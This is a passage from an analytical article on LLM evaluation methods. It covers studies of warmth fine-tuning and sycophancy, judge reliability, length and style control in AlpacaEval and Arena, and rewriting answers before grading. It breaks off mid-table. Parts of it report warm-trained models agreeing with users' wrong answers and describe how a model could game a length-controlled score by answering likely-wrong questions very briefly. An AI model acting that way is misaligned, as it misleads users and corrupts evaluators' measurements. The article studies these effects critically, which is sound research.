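These general scores changed little, except for Llama-8B's on MMLU. Mistral-Small lost 15 points on free-text questions and none on MMLU, while Llama-8B showed almost the reverse. Lost knowledge therefore doesn't explain the free-text results well. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth training changes how models trade accuracy against other aims in open conversation.

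But the grading method changed as well. Software extracted the final answers for MMLU and GSM8K, while an LLM judge read the full free-text answers. If the judge had marked down correct answers for their warm tone, the table would look much the same.

### Could the judge have produced the 7-point gap?

The judge, GPT-4o, graded one answer at a time and received both the correct answer and a typical incorrect one. Under its lenient instructions, it had to accept a response if any part agreed with the correct answer, and reject a response only if it endorsed the incorrect answer or contradicted the correct one. If the correct answer is 12, "Don't worry, we'll sort this out together! It's 12" should pass.

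Two of the researchers graded 235 of the responses that the judge graded, using the same criteria. They agreed with each other on 95.7%, and the judge agreed with one researcher on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%. That is good agreement for most purposes, but the judge differed from the researchers on 10% to 14% of responses, which is more than the 7.43-point effect.

A judge with the same error rates on warm and original models wouldn't create a gap between them. To produce the whole 7.43-point gap, the judge would have to reject about nine more of every 100 correct answers from warm models than from original ones. (The original models were right about 80% of the time, and 7.43/0.80 is about 9.3.) Ibrahim and colleagues drew their sample from both kinds of model but report only the overall agreement, so their check doesn't rule this out.

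Other results make it unlikely that the judge consistently marked down warm wording. When the researchers prompted some of the original models to be warm, Llama-70B's score on the plain questions rose from 78.1% to 82.5% with the same judge. Such a bias should have lowered the score, unless the prompt also made the answers much more accurate. Qwen-32B lost 4 points when prompted to be warm, so the effect of a warm prompt depends on the model.

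The sycophancy result is also hard to attribute to the judge. Warm models made 7.6 points more errors than the originals when the user expressed no belief, and 11.0 points more when the user suggested a wrong answer. A fixed penalty for warm wording would affect both comparisons about equally, so it can't explain the extra 3.4 points. The result for sad users is less certain, because a warm model probably offers more comfort to a sad user, which could affect the judge's grade and leave less space for an answer.

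Some of the published example answers are plainly wrong. When asked for the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, the warm version of GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it. No reasonable grader would accept that answer, though a few selected examples can't show how often this happens.

Responses without a clear answer are a more serious concern. The judge could choose only "correct" or "incorrect", and its instructions didn't cover responses that neither give the correct answer nor contradict it. Warm models may produce more of these responses, because reassurance can fill a response without answering the question. Marking them incorrect is defensible, but they show a change in helpfulness rather than a false belief.

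The researchers also limited responses to 300 tokens, or very roughly 1,200 characters, which may have cut some off before their conclusion. Warm responses were shorter on average, so the limit should have cut off fewer of them, although a comforting opening also delays the answer.

Refusals can't explain much of the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for phrases that signal a refusal and excluded the responses they found, except in the disinformation test, where refusals counted as correct. Their counts imply that they excluded about 1.1% of the original models' responses to the other three tests and 0.6% of the warm models'. The imbalance was larger for the Llama models on MedQA, where they excluded 633 of the original Llama-70B's 14,000 responses and only 50 of the warm version's. Even so, the exclusions could hardly have moved the average over all models by more than a point.

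### What the "cold" control rules out

Training on almost any new data can make a model worse at other tasks. To separate this from the effect of warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style. Depending on the test condition, these "cold" models' error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

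This is good evidence that the conversations alone didn't cause the damage in these three models. The control isn't exact for GPT-4o, because cold training was unstable and needed a lower learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model.

Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.3% to 85.4% after cold training. A few thousand rewritten chat responses are unlikely to have taught it that many facts. More direct answers may have prevented some errors, but they may also have been easier for the judge to read or more likely to finish within 300 tokens. The gap between warm and cold models therefore includes the effects of the cold style as well as those of warmth. A model trained on the same responses before they were rewritten would be a better baseline.

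### The reply: train on the same data without changing the tone

Shi and colleagues added that baseline. They returned to the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations and prepared a larger set of 15,870. One version kept the original responses ("no tone") and another rewrote them warmly. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table gives the change from the untrained model in percentage points, with the result for no-tone training before the slash and the result for warm training after it:

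| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Medical-o1 | −1 / −2 | −12 / −14 | −10 / −10 |
| GSM8K | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |

The first three tests take their questions from benchmarks that Ibrahim and colleagues also used. On these tests, the average loss was 6.3 points without a change of tone and 5.9 points with a warm tone. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the loss came from the mismatch between chat conversations and test questions, not from the warm tone.

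They then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. When the responses were warm, the average score on those three benchmarks fell by only about half a point, so training a model on warm responses need not make it less accurate. However, 900 of the examples came from GSM8K's training questions and 500 from MedQA's. These examples could have protected the scores by teaching the models how to answer the test questions, and the experiment did not include models trained on the same examples without a change of tone.

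The reply shows that a study of warmth needs a no-tone control. It doesn't show that Ibrahim and colleagues' result has the same cause, because the training differed too much. Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and at twice the learning rate of the earlier study's open models. The damage was also broader, since their models lost points on multiple-choice questions with or without warmth, whereas four of Ibrahim and colleagues' five warm models kept most or all of their MMLU score.

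The no-tone responses may also have been worse training material than they seem. They came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, and two of the three models in the reply are much newer and can write out long reasoning before answering. Training those two models on old chat responses could have discouraged that reasoning, which would help explain DeepSeek's large loss in arithmetic.

The reply also doesn't address the strongest part of the original study, the factual questions in which the user is sad or suggests a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues didn't test their no-tone models on such questions. Their sycophancy test uses opinion questions about politics, philosophy and language research, where agreeing with the user isn't a factual error.

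### A low baseline in the reply

Shi and colleagues' scores may also reflect how they graded the answers. Their untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% on GSM8K, while Ibrahim and colleagues got 77.1% with the same model on the same benchmark. This 38-point difference is much larger than any effect of warmth in either study.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and searched the response for the final number, while Shi and colleagues asked for JSON with a field containing a number without units, symbols or commas. Shi and colleagues scored the number by exact match, but their paper doesn't explain how the software extracted it or treated invalid JSON.

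A strict parser may have missed correct answers, but the format may also have caused real mistakes, for example if the model entered a number in the field without working out the sum.

The same model's score rose from 39% to 65% when the prompt told it to be warm, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the detailed prompt helping it organise its reasoning. In EMOFACT, adding an unrelated emotional sentence raised the score from 44% to 55%. Whatever the explanation, 39% is a poor estimate of the model's arithmetic ability, so the 14-point fall after no-tone training is weak evidence that the training damaged that ability. Chat training could instead have made the model worse at following the required format.

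Part of the reply still holds despite this problem. Qwen3 scored 83% on GSM8K with the same set-up, so the format worked for some models. The losses on TruthfulQA and MedQA were on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is usually easier to extract than a free-form one. An LLM judge graded Medical-o1, where no-tone and warm training also had similar effects. But the judge's form had separate fields for the reasoning and the final answer, so software may have had to split the response first. Format failures could therefore have affected several tests.

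The prompt may also have hidden some of the effect of warmth. Ten of the 11 scores for the untrained Llama model match those Shi and colleagues got with a minimal system prompt, which tells the model to focus on accuracy and avoid emotional language. If they used this prompt for the trained models too, they were asking the warm models to suppress the behaviour they were studying. Warm Llama still scored much higher for empathy in a counselling test, so the prompt didn't suppress all of that behaviour. But it could have made the warm and no-tone models more alike on factual questions.

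### What regrading would settle

Ibrahim and colleagues have published their data, so others can check their judge without training new models. People could label about 200 responses from the original models and 200 from the warm ones as correct, incorrect or without a clear answer. Comparing the judge's false-negative rates for the two groups would usually reveal a nine-point difference if there was one. The third label would show how much of the gap comes from vague or unfinished responses.

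The first step for Shi and colleagues' models is to regrade the saved responses with a more tolerant parser and report how many answers the strict parser missed, separately for the untrained, no-tone and warm versions. If Llama's 39% rises towards 77%, the strict parser caused much of the low baseline. If the responses contain only wrong numbers with no working, the errors are real, and the model should be tested again with room to show its working.

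Better grading can't show whether warmth or the training data caused the remaining errors. Separating the two requires comparing versions of the same models trained to be warm, cold or neither, using the same conversations and training settings. The tests should include plain questions, questions from sad users, and questions from users who suggest a wrong answer, where the case for an effect of warmth is strongest.

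The extra agreement with mistaken users is probably a real change in behaviour, and it may be partly reversible. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of longer conversations, an instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight recent models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Giving warm-trained models a similar instruction would show how many of the correct answers they can still produce. The instruction may also make them colder, since seven of the eight models in *FIGS* more often failed to acknowledge the user's feelings when told to prioritise accuracy. Grading only the facts would measure the gain in accuracy but not this loss of warmth.

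## Can statistics remove the effect of length and style?

The warmth study adjusted its error rates for answer length, and HealthBench takes points off long answers. Both corrections keep the grader's verdicts unchanged and estimate what the scores would be if the answers were equally long. This is called length control, and style control extends it to headings, lists and similar features. These methods are easy to apply because they need only the saved verdicts and the text of the answers, but they can also take away credit that a model deserved.

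### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark of 805 instructions like those people give a chatbot. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers always had the same length.

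They start by fitting a logistic model to the judge's preferences. In slightly simplified notation, for question *x*:

$$P(\text{prefers the tested model}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \varphi \tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The function σ again converts the total into a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 50%. The first term, θ, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, Δ<sub>x</sub> is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across questions, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh levels off near 1, so an answer that is already much longer gains almost nothing from being longer still. The last term adjusts for the question's difficulty, where γ<sub>x</sub> describes how difficult the question is for the baseline and ψ describes how much that difficulty affects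 the comparison.

They then set the length term to zero, predict the preference for every question again, and average the results:

$$\text{controlled win rate} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)$$

Suppose the fit gives θ = −0.4, φ = 1 and ψ = 0.5, with *s* = 600 characters. For a test of just three questions, the calculation would be:

| γ<sub>x</sub> | Length difference | Length term | Predicted preference | With the length term at zero |
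|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +600 | +0.76 | 70.3% | 52.5% |
| −1 | +1,200 | +0.96 | 51.6% | 28.9% |
| 0 | −300 | −0.46 | 29.7% | 40.1% |
| Average | | | 50.5% | 40.5% |

This model looks as good as the baseline before the correction but is clearly behind after it, because much of its success came on questions where it wrote the longer answer. On the last question its answer was shorter, so the correction raises its score.

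The corrected number still works like a win rate. The baseline gets exactly 50% against itself, and if model A wins 40% against model B, then B wins 60% against A. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lack these properties.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the question difficulties once, from all the models together. They then fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each tested model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores. The estimate of φ therefore depends on whether that one model does better on questions where its answers are longer.

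### What the correction changed

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models for concise answers, ordinary answers, and answers with as much detail as possible. Some of the results were:

| Model | Concise: raw → controlled win rate | Ordinary: raw → controlled | Detailed: raw → controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
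| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 15.8% | 9.2% → 19.3% | 12.8% → 22.0% |

They call a score gameable if such an instruction can change it a lot. They measure gameability by the score's standardised variation across the three prompts, which fell from 26% to 10%.

The improvement varied widely between models. The correction nearly removed the effect of the prompt for Mixtral and greatly reduced it for GPT-4 Turbo. But the range for the older GPT-4 only shrank from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Gameability fell partly because the correction roughly doubled these models' win rates, which makes the same number of points a smaller relative change. A developer could still have gained 5 points for Claude 2.1 by asking it for more detail.

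Some of the remaining movement in the controlled score may be legitimate. A model told to be concise can leave out useful information, and a good judge should then give its answer a lower score. The three-prompt test can't distinguish this from a leftover preference for length, so zero gameability is not necessarily the right target.

The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. A fine-tuned Mistral model from the company Snorkel had led Claude 3 Opus 34.9% to 29.0%, with answers almost twice as long. After the correction, Opus led 40.4% to 30.0%. Several other fine-tuned open models also fell, as we would expect if their developers had trained them to do well on AlpacaEval.

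Dubois and colleagues checked their results against Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with the correction for length. With so few models, the increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). As with the debiasing prompts, a closer match with human votes is weak evidence, because the voters favour longer answers too. If the increase is real, it probably means that GPT-4 Turbo had favoured length more than the voters did.

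### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of pairwise contests into ratings. Each model has a strength β, and the difference between two strengths gives the probability of a win. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the site at the time, adds terms for style:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\Big)$$

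Here *z*<sub>k</sub> measures how much answer A exceeds answer B on style feature *k*, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the feature's influence on the vote. The features are length and the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold passages. A single fit estimates both the strengths and the style weights, and the leaderboard then ranks the models by strength alone.

For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, then normalises the result. The division turns a 20-token difference into 2% for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 33% for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

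The fitted weights depend on which features are in the model:

| Features controlled | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, then an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's wins 56% of votes, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins only 50.8%. LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant feature. But the weight for lists is more than three times as large when length is left out, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. A weight measures what a feature adds to a prediction once the other features are known, so it may not show what would happen if someone removed the lists.

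The next table shows how style control changed some ranks in August 2024. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Two small models lost the most, and the larger Claude models gained. This result was popular because many people had found it hard to believe that GPT-4o mini was as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could still be wrong, because the length and formatting of the small models' answers may have been part of what made them useful.

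### The same method with a judge model

Votes on Chatbot Arena come from people, but the formula works equally well for the verdicts of a language model. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, applied it to Arena-Hard Auto, the benchmark of 500 difficult requests. They gave Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers:

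| Instruction to Llama 3.1 70B | Score without control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Avoid markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Without controls for length and style, asking the model for detail raised its score by 9 points. With the controls, no instruction raised the score above the ordinary model's, and Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores by changing length or markdown.

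Asking for markdown hardly changed the model's uncontrolled score, but its controlled score was almost 7 points below that of the ordinary model. The instruction may have made the answers worse while the extra formatting made up for it in GPT-4 Turbo's grading, in which case the correction is right. Or the extra formatting may have done little to raise the grades, and the correction subtracted points the model had never gained. The correction uses one set of style weights for all models, so it subtracts too much from a model whose formatting helps it less than average.

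Li and colleagues also compared their ranking of 20 models with a style-controlled version of the Arena ranking for hard English prompts. Controlling the judge's verdicts for style raised the rank correlation from 94.9% to 98.6%. This is a better comparison than AlpacaEval's, because both rankings are meant to exclude style. But if the correction unfairly penalises models that write long, thorough answers, it does so in both rankings, which would raise the correlation anyway. Length-controlled AlpacaEval reached 88.1% against the same Arena ranking, slightly below MT-Bench's 90.7%, so its earlier correlation of 0.98 depended a good deal on the choice of models and votes.

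### What Arena controls for in 2026

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, still uses style control. It uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because features are easy to add to it, according to its *FAQ*. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, so anyone can check how much it changes a model's position.

The effect of style varies by task, so a single weight for all tasks corrects too much in some and too little in others. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, response style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In August 2025, Arena therefore made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the issue. The judge models discussed earlier also preferred markdown much more strongly in mathematics than in creative writing.

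In 2025, Arena also experimented with controlling for emojis and emotional tone, using a Gemini model to sort tone into five levels from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers won 64% of contests against neutral ones, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones, winning 54%. Arena attributes this to some users asking the model to insult them as a joke. In those conversations a harsh tone is part of a good answer, so an adjustment that removes the effect of tone will penalise a model for doing what the user asked.

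The published leaderboards don't include a separate version with this sentiment control. But Arena added two other terms in May 2026, when it started to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a similar leaderboard, lists length, markdown and loading time among the factors it controls for.

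Controlling for an answer's position on the screen is easy to justify, because the model doesn't affect where its answer appears. Controlling for loading time is nearly as easy to justify if the aim is to compare the answers and not the service. Controlling for length is much harder to justify, because the model determines how long its answer is.

### Is length a bias or a result?

Suppose an update makes a model write longer answers and its score rises. The score could have risen for several reasons, and the right adjustment depends on which ones apply.

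A confounder is something that influences both of the quantities being compared. Hard questions, for example, may produce longer answers and also more mistakes. If one model happened to get more hard questions, an evaluator should adjust for difficulty. A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. If a model update lengthens the answers and the extra length raises the score, length is a mediator. Adjusting for length removes that part of the update's effect and leaves the direct effect, which does not pass through length.

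Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted mediator. LMSYS calls it a confounder, though it adds that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. The calculation is almost the same either way, but the name affects how people interpret the result. "The model is no better once we remove a confounder" sounds like a debunking, unlike "the model is no better apart from what it gains by writing more."

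An invented example shows how much can disappear. A model answers 100 arithmetic questions before and after an update, and a perfect grader marks them. The update makes the model show its working more often:

| Type of answer | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with working | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 54 of 60 right (90%) |
| Short, without working | 52 of 80 right (65%) | 26 of 40 right (65%) |
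| All | 70 of 100 right | 80 of 100 right |

The model gets ten more questions right, but its accuracy at either length is the same as before, so a length-controlled comparison would find no improvement. The adjustment has removed a real gain in accuracy, even though there was no grading error to correct. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives a similar example, in which explaining the reasoning makes an answer both longer and better.

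The total effect, which is 10 points, is the more useful figure for someone who will use the model as it comes. The direct effect is more useful to a developer who plans to set the length of the answers and wants to know which model does best at that length. Even then, the adjusted comparison is only reliable if nothing unmeasured affects both the length and the verdict. On that assumption, shorter answers explain little of the warmth study's error gap, which barely shrank after adjustment for length.

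Neither effect shows whether the grader is biased. To find out, the evaluator needs to know which answers are correct and compare the grader's verdicts on long and short ones. In the example, the grader passes all 72 long correct answers and all 78 short correct answers, so it has no length bias, even though length accounts for the whole improvement. Benchmarks with a reference answer allow this check on a sample with human labels. AlpacaEval and Arena mostly don't, because many of their requests have no single correct answer. They therefore rely on regression, and for the same reason it is hard to tell whether the regression has removed a bias or a real difference in quality.

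### A drop that shrank for one grader and not for another

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, ran into this problem when measuring empathy. Jisun looked for patterns of internal activity in small language models that correspond to two parts of empathy, showing an understanding of someone's feelings and responding with warmth. In one experiment, Jisun removed the pattern for understanding from Gemma 2 9B while it replied to 50 prompts, and as a control removed five random patterns instead.

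Replies without the pattern scored lower, but they were also much shorter, averaging 66 words instead of 100. Jisun therefore estimated the drop in three ways: unadjusted, adjusted for length, and adjusted for both length and prompt. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 7. A separate classifier, trained on human-labelled replies from Reddit, scored them from 0 to 2.

| Adjustment | Understanding, GPT-4o | Warmth, GPT-4o | Understanding, classifier |
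|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Length | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| Length and prompt | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

GPT-4o gave about 0.0067 points more for every extra word. For 34 missing words, that comes to 0.23 points, which is the whole difference between the raw drop and the drop adjusted for length. The 0.13-point drop that remains after the full adjustment could be due to chance.

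The drop measured by the classifier hardly changed. The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens of a reply, so text beyond that point can't raise the score, and it showed no clear tendency to score longer replies higher. This suggests that removing the pattern did more than shorten the replies.

We still can't conclude that GPT-4o's raw drop was mostly a grading error. A reply of 100 words has more room to show understanding than one of 66, so some of the lost points may have been deserved. The adjusted result also doesn't rule out a drop. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.08, which is compatible with most of the original drop.

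The classifier isn't a perfect reference either. It is meant to distinguish three levels of understanding, but in a test on 617 replies it never assigned the middle one. It also failed to separate pairs of replies that differed only in how specifically they described the person's feelings. Six volunteers who judged similar pairs did no better than chance, so their judgments can't show whether the classifier should have separated them. Still, adding a grader that can't detect the extra length was a good idea, and Jisun learned more with it than from the regression alone.

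### When one model always writes more

A regression can estimate the effect of length only if, for each kind of question, the data include some cases where the two models' answers are about equally long. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, or overlap. If one model always writes three times as much as the other, the data contain no comparisons at equal length, and the adjusted score is a guess based on the formula the regression assumes.

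AlpacaEval's formula shows how bad the guess can be. Suppose a model's answers are always two to three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, so that the tanh function is always between 0.96 and 1.00. Leaving out the question term, here are two possible explanations of its results:

| Explanation | θ | φ | Predicted raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker model that gains from length | −0.4 | 1 | 63.7% to 64.5% | 40.1% |
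| A better model, with no length effect | 0.6 | 0 | 64.6% | 64.6% |

The raw win rates are nearly identical, and 805 questions are far too few to distinguish them, but the controlled win rates differ by 24 points. Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty for large values of φ, so that the fit attributes an advantage to the model before attributing it to length. In a case like this, the penalty would favour the second explanation, and the wordy model would keep most of its advantage. We can't determine from the verdicts whether that is right.

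Arena's method works better in one respect. It calculates its style weights from contests between many models, some of which produce answers of similar length, and then applies them to the model that always writes more. In place of the missing comparisons, it assumes that voters respond to extra length in the same way for every model. The markdown result for Llama gives some reason to doubt such assumptions.

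Jisun's analysis had a milder form of the problem. Removing the pattern almost always shortened the reply, so estimating the effect at equal length partly relied on extrapolation. When Jisun averaged the control replies for each prompt and adjusted for the difference in length, the classifier's estimated drop was similar (0.22), but it was less certain and no longer quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

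Before adjusting for length, evaluators can check whether the models' answers overlap in length by plotting the length differences or counting how often each model wrote more. If few answers are similar in length, they can ask each model for answers of several lengths, as OpenAI did to set HealthBench's length penalty. This is clearly better than using the lengths the models produce by default. But a model told to write less also leaves out content, so the penalty still includes the value of that content.

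### Cutting answers short to raise the score

Once a leaderboard corrects for length, developers can try to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues tested an extreme way to do this. They kept the GPT-4 answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters.

Almost all of the cut answers lost, so the raw win rate was 3.7%. Because every very short answer lost and the answers of normal length did well, the regression attributed the losses to length. It therefore predicted that the model would win far more often if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty on φ and 12.2% with it, still more than three times the raw rate.

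They also tried this attack on two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate averages the results for answers longer than the baseline's with the results for shorter ones, giving each group equal weight. So if a model writes more than the baseline on 790 of the 805 questions, half its score depends on the other 15. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

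| Method | Points gained by cutting answers | Gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Every correction can be exploited in a way that the raw score can't. For example, a model could learn to give very brief answers to questions it is likely to get wrong, so that its losses look like an effect of length. This is more plausible than a model that stops after a few characters, which no serious developer would release and anyone who read the answers would notice. Publishing the raw win rate and the spread of answer lengths next to the controlled score would make the subtler exploit much easier to spot.

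## Can answers be rewritten into one style before grading?

Style normalization uses software to rewrite every answer into a common style before grading, whereas regression adjusts the scores afterwards. Once headings are removed, they can't affect the judge's scores, so there is no need to estimate their effect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a study of five judges that found strong preferences for markdown, recommends removing formatting differences before an LLM judge compares models, but this wasn't one of the nine methods it tested.

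### Removing markup or rewriting the text

The milder version uses rules to strip out headings, bold type, bullet points and emojis, and leaves the words alone. In the stronger version, a language model rewrites each answer to a set length in a neutral tone. Here is an answer to the question of how far away the Moon is, for which the reference answer is 384,400 km on average:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
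| Original | `## Distance to the Moon` `- The Moon is **roughly 384,000 km** away on average.` `- This varies, so it may be nearer tonight. Hope this helps!` |
| Markup removed by rule | Distance to the Moon. The Moon is roughly 384,000 km away on average. This varies, so it may be nearer tonight. Hope this helps! |
| Rewritten well by a model | The Moon is roughly 384,000 km away on average, but this varies and it may be nearer tonight. |
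| Rewritten badly by a model | The Moon is 384,000 km away, and it is nearer tonight. |

The last version reads as smoothly as the one above it, but it omits "on average" and presents a possibility as a fact.

Rules can damage an answer even though they are predictable. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a clean-up of about 92,000 rewritten abstracts that removes chatty openings such as "Here is a rewritten version:" and replaces special characters with plain ones in every text. One replacement turns superscript digits into ordinary digits, which does little harm in a study of writing style but would turn 10² into 102 in a mathematics answer. Similarly, a rule that deletes asterisks to remove bold type would turn `3*4` into `34`.

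*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) converted all answers to a Polish qualifying exam into markdown before GPT-4o graded them. This prevents parsing errors but doesn't remove headings from answers that use them heavily.

Rules can't shorten a rambling answer or remove an emotional tone without touching the words. For that, the evaluator needs a model.

### What a rewriter can change

Evaluators can instruct the rewriting model to keep the content unchanged. A prompt for shortening reviews in *VoirDire* (2026) includes the line "Keep every fact, number, name and claim." A formatting prompt in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* includes "do NOT fix errors", which matters because correcting a wrong answer before grading could earn it a grade it doesn't deserve.

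Models asked to change only an answer's style sometimes change its content too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to make chatbot replies more positive or more negative without changing anything else. One reply asked the user what "task rabbit" meant, but the positive version explained that Task Rabbit is a service for finding people to help with tasks. In a test, the rewriter would have supplied an answer that the tested model hadn't given, as extraction models sometimes do. Another reply called the vegetables it listed popular choices, and the negative version called them unpopular, which reversed the claim.

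Models often change how certain a statement sounds when they paraphrase it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings, and a judge model compared the certainty of each paraphrase with that of the original. The judge's ratings matched the consensus of human readers better than a typical reader's did. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases sounded either more certain or less certain than the original. Three extra instructions, including one to preserve certainty, reduced the average from 50.6% to 40.1%. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, as evaluators often do to make results repeatable, made the problem worse.

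Removing "I think" from the start of a factual answer shouldn't affect its grade for correctness, but rewriting "the drug may cause bleeding" as "the drug causes bleeding" changes the claim.

Rewriting every answer to a fixed length adds another risk, because the rewriter has to pad short answers. Setting a maximum length instead avoids the padding, but long answers still lose content.

A rewriter can raise a model's average score by correcting wrong answers or lower it by spoiling right ones, the same effects that false positives and false negatives have. These changes can also offset each other. If the rewriter corrects 5% of the wrong answers and spoils 1% of the right ones, a model with 800 right answers out of 1,000 gains 10 and loses 8, so its accuracy rises by only 0.2 percentage points although 18 answers have changed.

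### Checking the rewrites

For questions with short answers, software can extract the final answer from each response before and after rewriting and compare the two. A person can then read the mismatches.

The evaluator should also rewrite some answers that are known to be wrong and count how many become right. If none of 200 becomes right, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. (When something never happens in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.) The set should include small slips in otherwise good solutions, since a strong model is likely to correct those.

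Longer answers have no single result to extract, so people need to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) gives annotators a useful test for doubtful cases: if any possible evidence would support one version but not the other, the meaning has changed. But its guidelines also count a change from "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as only a shift in tone, and evaluators need to decide in advance whether they agree.

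In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), people reviewed 60 paraphrases and found 56 equivalent to the original, 4 slightly different and none materially different. With a sample this small, about 5% of all the paraphrases could still contain material changes.

Many studies save time by having a second model check the rewrites. In *SlopShape* (2026), a judge model found that 98.2% of 1,450 rewritten blog posts preserved every claim. *CHASE* (2026) reports pass rates between 90.3% and 96.4% for the first and last rounds it audited. It also rejects any rewrite with less than half or more than 1.5 times the original's word count. Its audit checked only for invented facts and missing citations or quotations, so a rewrite that dropped a hedge would pass.

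Such figures are only as good as the checker. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested four checkers by planting one error in each of 80 passages, such as "exactly 1.5 percent" in place of "roughly 1.5 percent". The checkers saw the error in an otherwise unchanged passage and again in a passage with all the other sentences reworded. In a third run, they judged the reworded passages with a checklist that covered facts, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causation. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the altered passage:

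| Checker | Rest of passage unchanged | Rest reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
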